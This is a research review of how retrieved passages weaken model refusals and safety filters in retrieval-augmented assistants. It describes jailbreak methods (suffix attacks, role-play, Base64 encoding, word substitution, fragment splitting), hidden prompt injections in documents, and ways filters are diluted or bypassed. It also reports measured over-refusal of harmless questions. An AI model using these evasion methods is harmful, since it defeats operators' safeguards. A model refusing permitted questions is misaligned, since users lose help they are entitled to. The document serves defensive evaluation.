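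In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated where the damage occurs by adding typing errors, spelling mistakes and visually similar characters to questions from six collections. In preliminary tests on two of these, correcting the question for only the search or only the model improved the answers. Correcting it for both worked best, so the errors affect both the search and the model's use of the results.

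These tests changed only a few characters. Base64 changes the whole question, so it would probably harm the search more, but how much more is unclear. Some newer search systems may cope well with minor misspellings. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) suggests that training on untidy web text may help them, though its results don't prove this.

Correcting the question before the search can also help honest users, but it carries risks similar to those of normalising. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) points out that spell checkers often mistake new or specialist terms, such as "agentic", for errors. An assistant that silently miscorrected the name of a medicine or a benefit could retrieve a page about something else.

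## How retrieved passages change what the model refuses

A model that refuses a harmful question may answer it when the system adds retrieved passages to its input. This can happen even when the passages are harmless and nobody has planted anything in the collection. A refusal rate measured without retrieved passages can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

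An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions from nine public datasets. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed an attacker who simply asks for harmful content. For each question, a keyword search retrieved the five best matches from English Wikipedia as of June 2024, split into about 20 million passages.

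Each model answered every question under three instructions: to use only its own knowledge, only the passages, or both. The two retrieval versions gave nearly the same results, so the figures below are for the passages-only version, which is closest to GOV.UK Chat. Llama Guard 2 judged whether each answer was unsafe, and agreed with a second judge model 85 per cent of the time.

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, or from about 17 answers to more than 500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share changed little, from 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Zephyr, which had no safety training, gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions with or without retrieval.

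The models that were safest without retrieval mostly remained the safest with it. A refusal test run without retrieval can therefore still help an operator choose between models, even if it underestimates how often the chosen model will give harmful answers.

### Safe passages are not enough

An and colleagues checked whether the models gave unsafe answers because they were repeating harmful information from Wikipedia. They had two models judge whether each set of five passages contained an unsafe answer to the question. They counted a set as unsafe if both judges found one, then removed false alarms by hand. By this standard, 94.7 per cent of the sets were safe. The table shows how often seven of the models gave unsafe answers in each case.

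| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers far more often when the retrieved passages were unsafe, but such passages were rare. Of the 5,592 questions, about 296 had an unsafe set of passages and 5,296 had a safe one. The model gave unsafe answers to 31.5 per cent of the first group (about 93 answers) and 7.9 per cent of the second (about 418). About 82 per cent of its unsafe answers therefore followed safe passages, so removing every unsafe passage would have prevented fewer than one in five.

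The last column probably exaggerates the effect of unsafe passages. Most of those passages were about malware, one of Llama 3 8B's weakest subjects even without retrieval, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the passages. Some "safe" sets may also have contained useful hints, because both judges had to agree that a passage was unsafe and the manual review corrected only false alarms.

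Even a single retrieved passage noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the share of unsafe answers.

### Repurposed passages and the model's own knowledge

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved passages were safe, and noticed two behaviours. In the first, the model repurposed harmless information. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, but complied when given five passages about car chases and related subjects. One passage described GPS trackers that police attach to fleeing cars, and the model recommended these trackers to the driver. The advice makes no sense, but it still uses the passage for a harmful purpose.

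In the second behaviour, the model drew on its own knowledge despite the instruction to use only the passages. Most of the car-chase guide came from what the model had learned in training. Similarly, the door assistant might retrieve a harmless history of front doors, start to summarise it and then add the real door's colour. The colour was never in the passages, so removing documents from the collection would not have prevented the leak.

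The researchers suspect that relevant passages make a model treat the subject as acceptable, and that a request to summarise documents differs from the requests developers trained it to refuse. They also suspect that once the model starts answering, it draws on whatever it knows in order to help. They did not test these ideas, which resemble both of Wei and colleagues' explanations of jailbreaks: the instruction to answer from documents competes with the tendency to refuse, and safety training may not generalise to inputs full of documents.

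A model that sticks to its documents on ordinary questions may not do so on harmful ones. An and colleagues gave the models harmless questions with five unrelated passages, so a correct answer had to come from the model's own knowledge. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.3 per cent correctly, which suggests that it was closely following the instruction to use only the passages. Yet it wrote most of the car-chase guide from memory. Operators who rely on such an instruction therefore need to test it with harmful questions too.

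### From seven risk categories to sixteen

An and colleagues sorted the questions into 16 categories, based largely on OpenAI's usage policy. Some cover plainly dangerous requests, such as those for malware, physical harm, fraud or harm to children. Others cover topics that depend more on who is asking and why, including political campaigning, tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law or medicine.

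Without retrieval, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 categories, with the highest rates in unauthorised legal practice, malware and financial advice. With retrieval, it gave unsafe answers in all 16, and the rate rose in every category. The rise within each category is better evidence of a general weakness than the increase from seven categories to 16. The model gave only about 17 unsafe answers without retrieval, which were unlikely to cover every category, compared with about 500 with retrieval.

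Other models given the same passages changed in different ways, so the passages alone can't explain which subjects became riskier. An operator who changes the answering model should repeat the tests for each subject, even if the documents stay the same.

The categories also need adapting to the service. An and colleagues point out that answering a legal question from a collection of statutes may not count as unauthorised legal practice. A benefits assistant has to explain eligibility rules, so a judge using the general categories might count some correct answers as failures.

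### Why Gemma looked safe

Gemma 7B, an early open model from Google, seemed to resist the effect of retrieval. Its share of unsafe answers fell from 3.4 to 2.2 per cent when it was given safe passages. To find out why, An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma answered 42.5 per cent correctly and refused 22.2 per cent, often because it wrongly classed the passages as irrelevant. The other models answered at least 63.6 per cent correctly and refused at most 4.7 per cent.

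Gemma's low rate of harmful answers thus came partly from being bad at using documents. The same refusals would frustrate ordinary users, and making the model better at finding answers could also make it less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, had the highest accuracy of the eleven models, at 77.8 per cent, and still gave very few unsafe answers.

### Attacks that stopped working with retrieval

Retrieval had the opposite effect on GCG and AutoDAN, two attacks that add an automatically generated suffix to a harmful question. Both use the model's internal calculations to search for tokens that make a compliant answer more likely. GCG's suffixes are unreadable, while AutoDAN's resemble ordinary language. The attacker needs full access to the model, which users of a commercial assistant don't have.

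An and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, each on 50 questions that the model had refused both with and without retrieval. They ran each attack five times per question. Many suffixes worked against Llama 3 8B without retrieval, but most of those failed when the system added passages. AutoDAN's suffixes were slightly more likely than GCG's to keep working, and attack success dropped less for Mistral.

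These attacks are fragile because the search fits the suffix to one exact input, and retrieved passages add a great deal of text to that input. The passages can also change how an answer normally begins. Without retrieval, the researchers searched for suffixes that would make Llama 3 8B start with "Here is", but with passages its answers typically began by referring to the documents.

The researchers then searched for suffixes with five retrieved passages already in the input. These suffixes worked well with those passages, but in use the suffix became part of the search query, so the system retrieved different passages and the success rate fell. It was still higher than for suffixes found without retrieval. An attacker who could make the search return the same passages each time might do better.

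This is little evidence about role-play, policy puppetry or encoding attacks. A role-play story about a girl and her front door doesn't depend on an exact string of tokens, and it means the same after five retrieved passages about paint. A fake policy file still looks like a policy file, and a capable model can still decode Base64. These prompts also affect which passages are retrieved, but it is hard to predict whether those passages would help or hinder the attack.

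The closest evidence is *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), which tested small open models on 500 prompts that used various jailbreak techniques, including role-play. Adding Wikipedia passages raised the share of harmful answers from 81.7 to 87.3 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 68.5 to 77.4 per cent for the 14B version. The share fell slightly, from 56.3 to 54.9 per cent, for a model from the Mistral-NeMo family. Unlike in the suffix tests, retrieval gave these models little or no protection. But the results combine many techniques, so they can't show how retrieval affects role-play in particular.

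### Tests on newer models

The newest models An and colleagues tested date from 2024. Later researchers have found similar effects, though mostly in small open models. Zhan and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 313 plain harmful requests and found that retrieval raised the share of harmful answers from 14.3 to 51.0 per cent. When they removed unsafe documents from the results of a search agent, a system that writes its own search queries, the share fell only from 36.3 to 35.2 per cent.

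In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on five models, including Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On one set of harmful requests, Gemma 3 refused 88 per cent without retrieval but 63 per cent with a Wikipedia search. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering raised the rate to 79 per cent. In another test, with Llama 3.2, one retrieved document accounted for most of the change. But the agents had different instructions from the plain models, so some of the effect may come from telling a model to search and report.

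The effect can be larger in systems that do more than a single search. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 7 to 49 per cent when the model QwQ-32B worked as a web research agent.

The most carefully controlled replication found more mixed results. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions and supplied the documents directly, so that search quality could not affect the results. The documents either contained the answer, covered the same topic without answering the question, or were unrelated and harmless. The table shows how often the models gave the specific harmful information requested.

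| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents containing the answer greatly increased harmful answers from every model. Since the questions were the same in each column, this is firmer evidence than An and colleagues' comparison of safe and unsafe passages. Documents on the same topic had much less effect. When three safety models judged the answers for harm in general, these documents clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen 2.5. Phi-4's rate rose slightly but remained very low, and the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents.

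The choice of questions may explain some of this difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser based theirs on particular facts in Wikipedia articles, which a model may not know without the article. An and colleagues included requests for guides and speeches, which a model can write from general knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also rejected any documents on the same topic that even partly answered the question, so they may have excluded hints that the earlier study counted as safe.

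The results for unrelated documents suggest that relevance matters when retrieval weakens refusals, at least for Qwen 2.5. Every document condition used the same instruction to answer only from the documents, yet unrelated documents produced the safest answers of all. If the instruction or the extra length were enough to make models comply, unrelated documents should have increased harmful answers too.

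None of these studies includes the leading closed models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that a model can use documents well and still refuse, but an operator can't assume every newer model does both.

### Narrow document collections

An assistant for childcare and driving licences will usually retrieve nothing relevant to a question about weapons. The results for unrelated documents suggest that retrieving irrelevant passages makes a harmful answer less likely. However, the model may be refusing only because it lacks information. In one example, Phi-4 refused a violent request as inappropriate when it had no documents, but when given documents about gardening, it said only that the documents did not cover the subject. Such a refusal may disappear if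 the operator adds more documents.

The protection is also weakest on the collection's own subjects. In a collection about benefits, a question about how to cheat on a claim would retrieve guidance on eligibility and evidence, and this relevant but harmless material might make the model more likely to answer. No published test seems to have measured this on a real, specialised collection, so operators should include misuse of their own subject in their tests.

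Retrieved passages can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless questions with mixtures of harmless and harmful passages in six areas, including medicine, law and finance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4 per cent of the questions, while the older Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7 per cent. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law.

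The researchers assembled these passages themselves and included far more harmful text than most organisations would have in their documents. But a poisons helpline or a fraud department needs documents that describe dangerous or illegal acts. An assistant there might refuse a legitimate question because of a passage the user never saw, and rewording the question would help only if it changed what the search retrieved.

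## How retrieved passages change the filter's verdict

Many content filters are language models, so retrieved passages can change their verdicts if the operator includes them in the filter's input. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues measured how often ordinary, harmless passages do this.

### Two verdicts on the same question

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public datasets. They gave each question to five filters twice, first alone and then with the five best matches from English Wikipedia. Three were versions 2, 3 and 4 of Llama Guard. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, general models that the researchers used as filters by giving them Llama Guard's instructions and a low reasoning setting.

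To test the same five models as output filters, the researchers had eight models answer the questions with the passages attached, which produced 54,179 answers. Each filter judged every answer twice, once with only the question and answer, and once with the passages as well.

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the filter's verdicts with and without retrieved passages differ. A negative flip turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a positive flip does the reverse. Suppose an operator tests an input filter on 100 questions that break the rule about the door's colour. Without passages, the filter flags 90 of them. With passages about the history of front doors, it misses eight of those 90 but flags three of the other ten. The flip rate is 11 per cent, with eight negative flips and three positive ones, but the number of questions caught falls by only five.

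A low flip rate means a filter is consistent, not that it is accurate. A filter that passed everything would have a flip rate of zero. But an operator can calculate the rate without knowing the correct verdicts, by running the filter twice on its own users' questions.

### How often the verdicts flipped

When filters checked the user's input, adding retrieved passages changed their verdicts in 10.9 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 3 per cent to 24 per cent, the latter for Llama Guard 4, the newest model in its family. In 72 per cent of these changes, the filter flagged a harmful question without the passages but let it through with them.

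The filters missed an average of 7.3 more harmful questions per 100 when they were given the retrieved passages. Since 10.9 verdicts per 100 flipped, about 9.1 were negative flips (from caught to missed) and 1.8 were positive (from missed to caught), so about 83 per cent of flips were negative. The published figure of 72 per cent is probably an average of the five filters' own percentages, which would give a filter with few flips as much weight as one with many, such as Llama Guard 4.

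When the filters checked outputs, retrieved passages flipped their verdicts in 8.4 per cent of cases on average, and the ranking differed from that on input. Llama Guard 4 was the most consistent of its family. gpt-oss-20b, the second most consistent filter on input, was the least consistent on output, flipping in about 15 per cent of cases. A filter's consistency on input is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on output, and vice versa. Flip rates also varied with the model that wrote the answer. Llama Guard 2 and 4 flipped least on answers written by Gemma 7B, while gpt-oss-20b flipped most on them.

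The answers came without correct labels, so the researchers examined 150 output flips by hand, 30 for each filter. They judged 96 (64 per cent) to be negative, meaning that the retrieved passages had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Llama Guard 3 was the exception, with only ten negative flips out of 30, so the passages corrected its verdicts more often than they made them wrong. Thirty flips are too few to give a precise figure for any one filter, but the overall majority is unlikely to be due to chance.

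### One passage is enough

A single passage changed many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. When gpt-oss-20b filtered output, its flip rate rose from 12.4 per cent with one passage to 15.5 per cent with eight. The flip rates of the other output filters rose by at most 1.5 percentage points. The passages came with a short instruction to answer from the documents and the model's own knowledge, which may explain some of the first passage's effect.

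Irrelevant passages changed verdicts too. When the researchers replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for four of the five output filters. Among the input filters, the flip rate fell for three and rose for the other two, including Llama Guard 4. Replacing the keyword search with a search by meaning lowered the flip rate for all five input filters and four of the five output filters, but many verdicts still flipped.

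Some of this instability has nothing to do with retrieval. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that filters frequently change their verdicts when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. If a text scores close to the threshold, almost any change may flip the verdict. But the retrieved passages probably do more than disturb borderline verdicts, because that alone should produce roughly as many flips towards "unsafe" as towards "safe", and when filters checked input, most flips went towards "safe".

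### The pull towards "safe"

The same tendency appeared in 1,569 harmless questions from two collections designed to provoke needless refusals. On average, about 14 per cent of input verdicts flipped. Only a third of those flips introduced false positives, and the rest removed them. If those averages hold for the flips as a whole, the false positive rate fell by about five percentage points.

The passages thus had much the same effect as a more lenient threshold. An operator troubled by false alarms might welcome that, but would do better to change the threshold deliberately. A third of the flips on harmless questions created a new false alarm, so the passages also made the filter more erratic. The shift towards leniency was less clear on output. Of 200 hand-labelled flips, including 50 on answers to harmless questions, 46.5 per cent went from "safe" to "unsafe".

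The researchers suggest that filters may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a longer text leaves them uncertain. Another possibility is dilution, because the harmful question becomes a small part of what the filter reads. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested dilution in *LongGuard* by surrounding short harmful samples with increasing amounts of harmless Wikipedia text. The table shows the detection rates of three of their 15 filters. The last is a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for filtering.

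| Filter | About 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

Five of the Wikipedia passages used by She and colleagues come to at least about 800 words. Around that length, Llama Guard 4 had already lost more than half of its detection rate, while the gpt-oss filter had lost almost none. This matches She and colleagues' ranking of the input filters.

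To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful sample. Between the shortest and longest texts, average detection fell from 85.4 to 67.5 per cent with these copies and from 76.0 to 25.1 per cent with harmless filler. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore came from dilution. In six of the filters, the weight given to the harmful text at the verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found a similar loss when language models had to pick out harmful sentences.

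Dilution doesn't explain every result. If it did, ten passages would impair the filter much more than one, but She and colleagues found only a small difference. Their template put the user's question last, under its own label, which may have made it easier for the filter to detect than a sample placed anywhere in a long text.

### More reasoning and a revised prompt

The first of two remedies tested was to have the gpt-oss models reason for longer. This lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on input and 1.5 on output. The share of its input flips that were negative (from harmful to safe) fell but remained above half, so it still missed more harmful questions with passages than without. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. Longer reasoning also makes every check slower and more expensive.

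The researchers then rewrote the filters' instructions to say that the user's message might contain retrieved passages, which the filter should ignore. Flip rates fell for three of the five input filters and all five output filters. However, for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became incorrect.

They did not try retraining the filters. *Guarding the Meaning* trained filters to give the same verdict on different wordings of the same text, which made their verdicts change less often and usually improved accuracy on standard safety tests. Similar training might teach a filter to disregard retrieved passages, but the paper tested rewording and did not test retrieval.

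### What the filter should read

An operator can avoid these flips by not sending the passages to the filter that judges the question. But the passages may contain hidden instructions, so leaving them unchecked creates a different vulnerability. The table compares three arrangements.

| The filter reads | A harmful question | Instructions hidden in a passage | Harm visible only in the combination |
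|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Passages can't change the verdict | Misses them | Misses it |
| The question and passages together | May miss it because of the passages | May catch them, if trained to | May catch it |
| The question and each passage separately | Passages can't change the verdict | Can catch them, with a suitable detector | Misses it |

GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check covers only the user's text, not the retrieved passages. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests this arrangement for retrieval-augmented assistants on Amazon's Bedrock service, on the grounds that search results come from trusted sources, and adds that checking less text is faster and cheaper. Developers put tags around the user's text to mark what should be checked, and AWS recommends using a new random label in the tags for every request. A user who could predict the label might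 close the tag early and put text outside the check.

Protection is worse if a developer forgets the tags on calls that accept them, because Bedrock's harm filters then check the whole prompt, including retrieved passages, while its prompt-attack filter checks nothing. She and colleagues did not test Bedrock's filters, so it is unclear how often passages would change the filters' verdicts.

It is reasonable to assume that search results are trustworthy when only the operator's staff can edit the collection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that an attacker can get a document into other collections through ordinary channels, such as a product review or a support ticket. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. The risk is even greater on the open web, where a survey cited in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection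 Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly 70 per cent of them in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

Giving the passages to a general harm filter doesn't solve this. In the same paper's tests, a small version of Llama Guard 3 caught 43.7 per cent of attacks hidden in passages, while a small model trained for the task caught 99.4 per cent, with a false positive rate of 2.6 per cent. The difference is unsurprising, because an instruction to recommend one brand of paint doesn't fit any of the usual categories of harm. The specialised detector caught nothing when the researchers withheld the passages. Giving it the question as well as the passages reduced false alarms, because it could check whether the two fitted together.

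Filters can also need context to judge a request or action correctly. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested filters for AI agents on 24 actions that look cautious but are harmful in the circumstances, such as waiting for a review when a process needs to be stopped at once. Filters that read only the action are prone to miss such cases. A language model that also received the current circumstances caught all 24 and blocked none of the 24 correct actions. The paper treats this as the best achievable result, since the model had all the relevant facts. Wikipedia passages about car chases, by contrast, do not change whether a request for help in escaping the police is harmful.

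Several products support separate checks on user messages and retrieved text. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes a software library with separate stages for the user's message, the retrieved passages and the answer. The classic version of Microsoft's Foundry platform checks the latest user message for harmful content and, optionally, jailbreaks. If the developer marks the documents, the platform can also check them for hidden instructions and check whether the answer is faithful to them. Microsoft's guidance allows marked documents inside the user's message but doesn't specify whether the harm filters skip them there, so an operator should test this.

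A separate check can also act on one passage without rejecting the user's question. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) describes a system that scores each passage and drops those that look hostile. If the score is intermediate, the system keeps the passage but asks the answering model to cite its sources.

Splitting the text also counters dilution. Chen and colleagues divided long texts into pieces of at most 512 words, ran the filter on each piece and flagged the whole text if any piece was flagged. When they adjusted the piece size to the length of the text, six filters' scores rose by about 22 percentage points on average across five tests, although filters that already handled long texts well gained little. Splitting takes more computation, and each extra check can raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces and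 its errors are independent, checking a question and five passages separately would raise at least one false alarm in about 6 per cent of harmless cases. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, combine the scores of the pieces according to how the pieces relate to one another, and report better detection and fewer false positives on long answers.

Checking the question and the passage separately still misses harm that depends on the combination. A user might ask "What does the second document say about number 12?" and the document might say that number 12 was painted green. Neither is suspicious by itself, but an answer that repeats the colour breaks the rule. An output filter given the rule could catch that answer. If the answer is just "Green", though, the filter also needs the question, and perhaps the passage, to identify the word as the door's colour.

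### Disguised questions

Nearly all the harmful questions in the study by She and colleagues were plainly worded, and at most 140 came from a collection of generated attack prompts. The effect of passages on jailbreak verdicts therefore has to be inferred, and it probably varies by attack. A role-play story that only just triggers a filter might get through with very little harmless text added. A long fake policy file would make up more of the combined text than a one-line question, so passages would dilute it less. Passages can hardly worsen how small filters such as Llama Guard 3 perform on Base64 prompts, because these filters already miss such prompts without passages.

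Users can also hide a harmful instruction in a long, harmless text written by a language model, which is one of the attacks Chen and colleagues tested. Six filters caught 65 per cent of these prompts on average, and 81 per cent when they checked the text in pieces. Keeping retrieved passages away from the input filter doesn't prevent this attack, because all the harmless text is in the user's message.

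## How layers of checks work together

An assistant with several checks can survive the failure of one of them, as long as another catches the attack. For a forbidden answer to reach the user, the input filter has to pass the question, the model has to answer instead of refusing, and the output filter has to pass the answer. The probability that all three happen is

P(I) × P(M | I) × P(O | I and M)

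where I, M and O stand for those three events and the vertical bar means "given that". P(M | I) is the share of attacks that the model answers among those the input filter has passed, which may differ from the share it answers among all attacks. Operators usually know only each layer's overall failure rate. Multiplying those rates gives the right result only if the layers fail independently.

### Two assistants with the same failure rates

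Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to learn the door's colour. Separate tests have shown that the input filter misses 20 per cent of such attempts, the model answers 10 per cent, and the output filter misses 20 per cent of answers that name the colour. If the failures are independent, 200 attempts pass the input filter, the model answers 20 of them and the output filter misses four. The success rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.4 per cent.

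Now suppose that 200 of the attempts are encoded and ask for an encoded answer, while the other 800 are in plain language. Both filters catch all the plain-language attempts and none of the encoded ones, so each still misses 20 per cent overall. The model answers 10 per cent of each kind.

| | Independent failures | One disguise defeats both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Past the input filter | 200 | 200 |
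| Answered by the model | 20 | 20 |
| Past the output filter | 4 | 20 |

Five times as many attacks succeed, although no layer's failure rate has changed. The second assistant is also more vulnerable to an attacker who learns from each attempt. Once the attacker notices that code works and uses only that, 100 of every 1,000 attempts succeed, as many as would succeed without the filters.

Filters built on the same model, like the two in GOV.UK Chat, are especially likely to share a weakness. Two checks can also overlap so much that one adds little, as Llama Guard's input and output checks did against the CodeChameleon attack.

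### A three-layer framework for retrieval-augmented chatbots

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, from June 2026, reports results for every combination of its three layers, so readers can check whether the layers failed independently. The first layer screens the user's message with a list of known attack phrases and a small trained classifier. It decodes Base64 and standardises characters before comparing the text with the list.

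The second layer labels each piece of the model's input as coming from the operator, the document collection or the user, and directs the model to refuse instructions that conflict with those from a higher-ranked source. It also scans retrieved passages for known attack phrases. The third layer checks the answer for text copied from the operator's instructions, signs that the model has accepted a new role, harmful content, and a style unlike the assistant's usual one.

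The researchers attacked a customer-support assistant running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn. The table shows averages across the three models, and its third column shows what the success rate would have been if the layers had failed independently. For example, input screening alone let through 62 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (44.2 ÷ 71.4), and the output audit alone let through 54 per cent. If these two layers had failed independently, the success rate with both in place would have been 71.4 × 0.62 × 0.54, or about 24 per cent.

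| Active layers | Attack success rate | Rate if independent | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Source labels and passage scan | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Output audit | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Input and labels | 31.5% | 32% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 24% | 6.9% |
| Labels and output | 22.4% | 28% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17% | 4.8% |

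The input and output checks together did slightly worse than independent layers would have, while all three layers together did better. One plausible reason is that the layers cover different attack routes. Input screening can't detect instructions hidden in a document, but the passage scan can. The paper also claims that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, but its own figures contradict this. The three separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, and the combined reduction was 60.1.

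The false positive rate for the full framework is also hard to believe, because it is lower than the 7.4 per cent for the labels and output audit alone. Adding a third layer can't unblock a harmless question that another layer has blocked, so the rate shouldn't fall. The paper suggests that the labels leave fewer attacks for the output audit to deal with, but that can't explain the drop, because the rate is measured on harmless questions.

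Most of the 5,080 samples went into training and tuning, and the results come from 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. The attacks fell into five categories: 74 that told the model to ignore its instructions, 62 role hijackings, 48 attempts to extract the operator's instructions, 52 poisoned entries in the document collection and 48 hostile retrieved documents. Role hijacking, which assigns the model a new, unrestricted persona, is the closest category to role-play framing.

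The paper charts its breakdown of success rates but gives exact figures only for the overall average. It reports that leaks of confidential text, chiefly the operator's instructions, were the rarest successes under the full framework, because the output audit can compare the answer with the original. Role hijacking is harder to catch this way because a model that has taken on a new persona need not copy anything. Even an exact figure for role hijacking would be a rough estimate of the true rate. If 7 of the 62 attempts had succeeded, about the overall average, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent.

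The test may also have been too easy. The researchers had GPT-4o reword each original attack twice, and they don't say whether versions of the same attack appeared in both the training and test data. If they did, the classifier had trained on near-copies of some test attacks. The only jailbreak the paper covers is role hijacking, so its results offer little evidence about stories within stories or policy puppetry.

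### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies about how its layers perform, and both real users and paid attackers have tried them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of classifiers, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules that lists what is permitted, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as helping someone obtain restricted chemicals.

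A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each rule. Software then translates, rewords or disguises many of them using known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the resulting examples. Its staff can cover a new subject by changing the rules and generating new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

The output classifier checks an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading at once, but if the system stops an answer, they have already seen the part before the stop.

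Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that could get an early prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of layers. The prompts succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with it. Safety training probably made so little difference because the testers had reworded their questions to seem innocent. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. They gave no figure for the output classifier alone, so we can't tell from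 these results whether the two classifiers failed independently.

The researchers built a cheaper version with smaller classifiers and tested it on automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

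Determined testers still bypassed the checks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. British and American government testers also found weaknesses involving ciphers and character substitution, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). One of their universal jailbreaks used encoding to evade the filters, and Anthropic responded by changing the system's design instead of just blocking that attack. The government testers had internal documents and could see the classifiers' scores, which gave them far more information than an ordinary user has.

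### Checking the question and answer together

Suppose a user tells the door assistant to say "Tuesday" whenever it means green, then asks what colour the door is. The answer "Tuesday" looks harmless to a filter that checks only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used this kind of substitution against the first generation of classifiers. Attackers also split a request into harmless-looking fragments for the model to reassemble. Both methods work because each filter receives only half of the exchange.

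To solve this, the researchers built an "exchange classifier", which checks the question first, and then checks the question and answer together as the model writes the answer. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the two separate classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers added a first classifier that needs less computation. It checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

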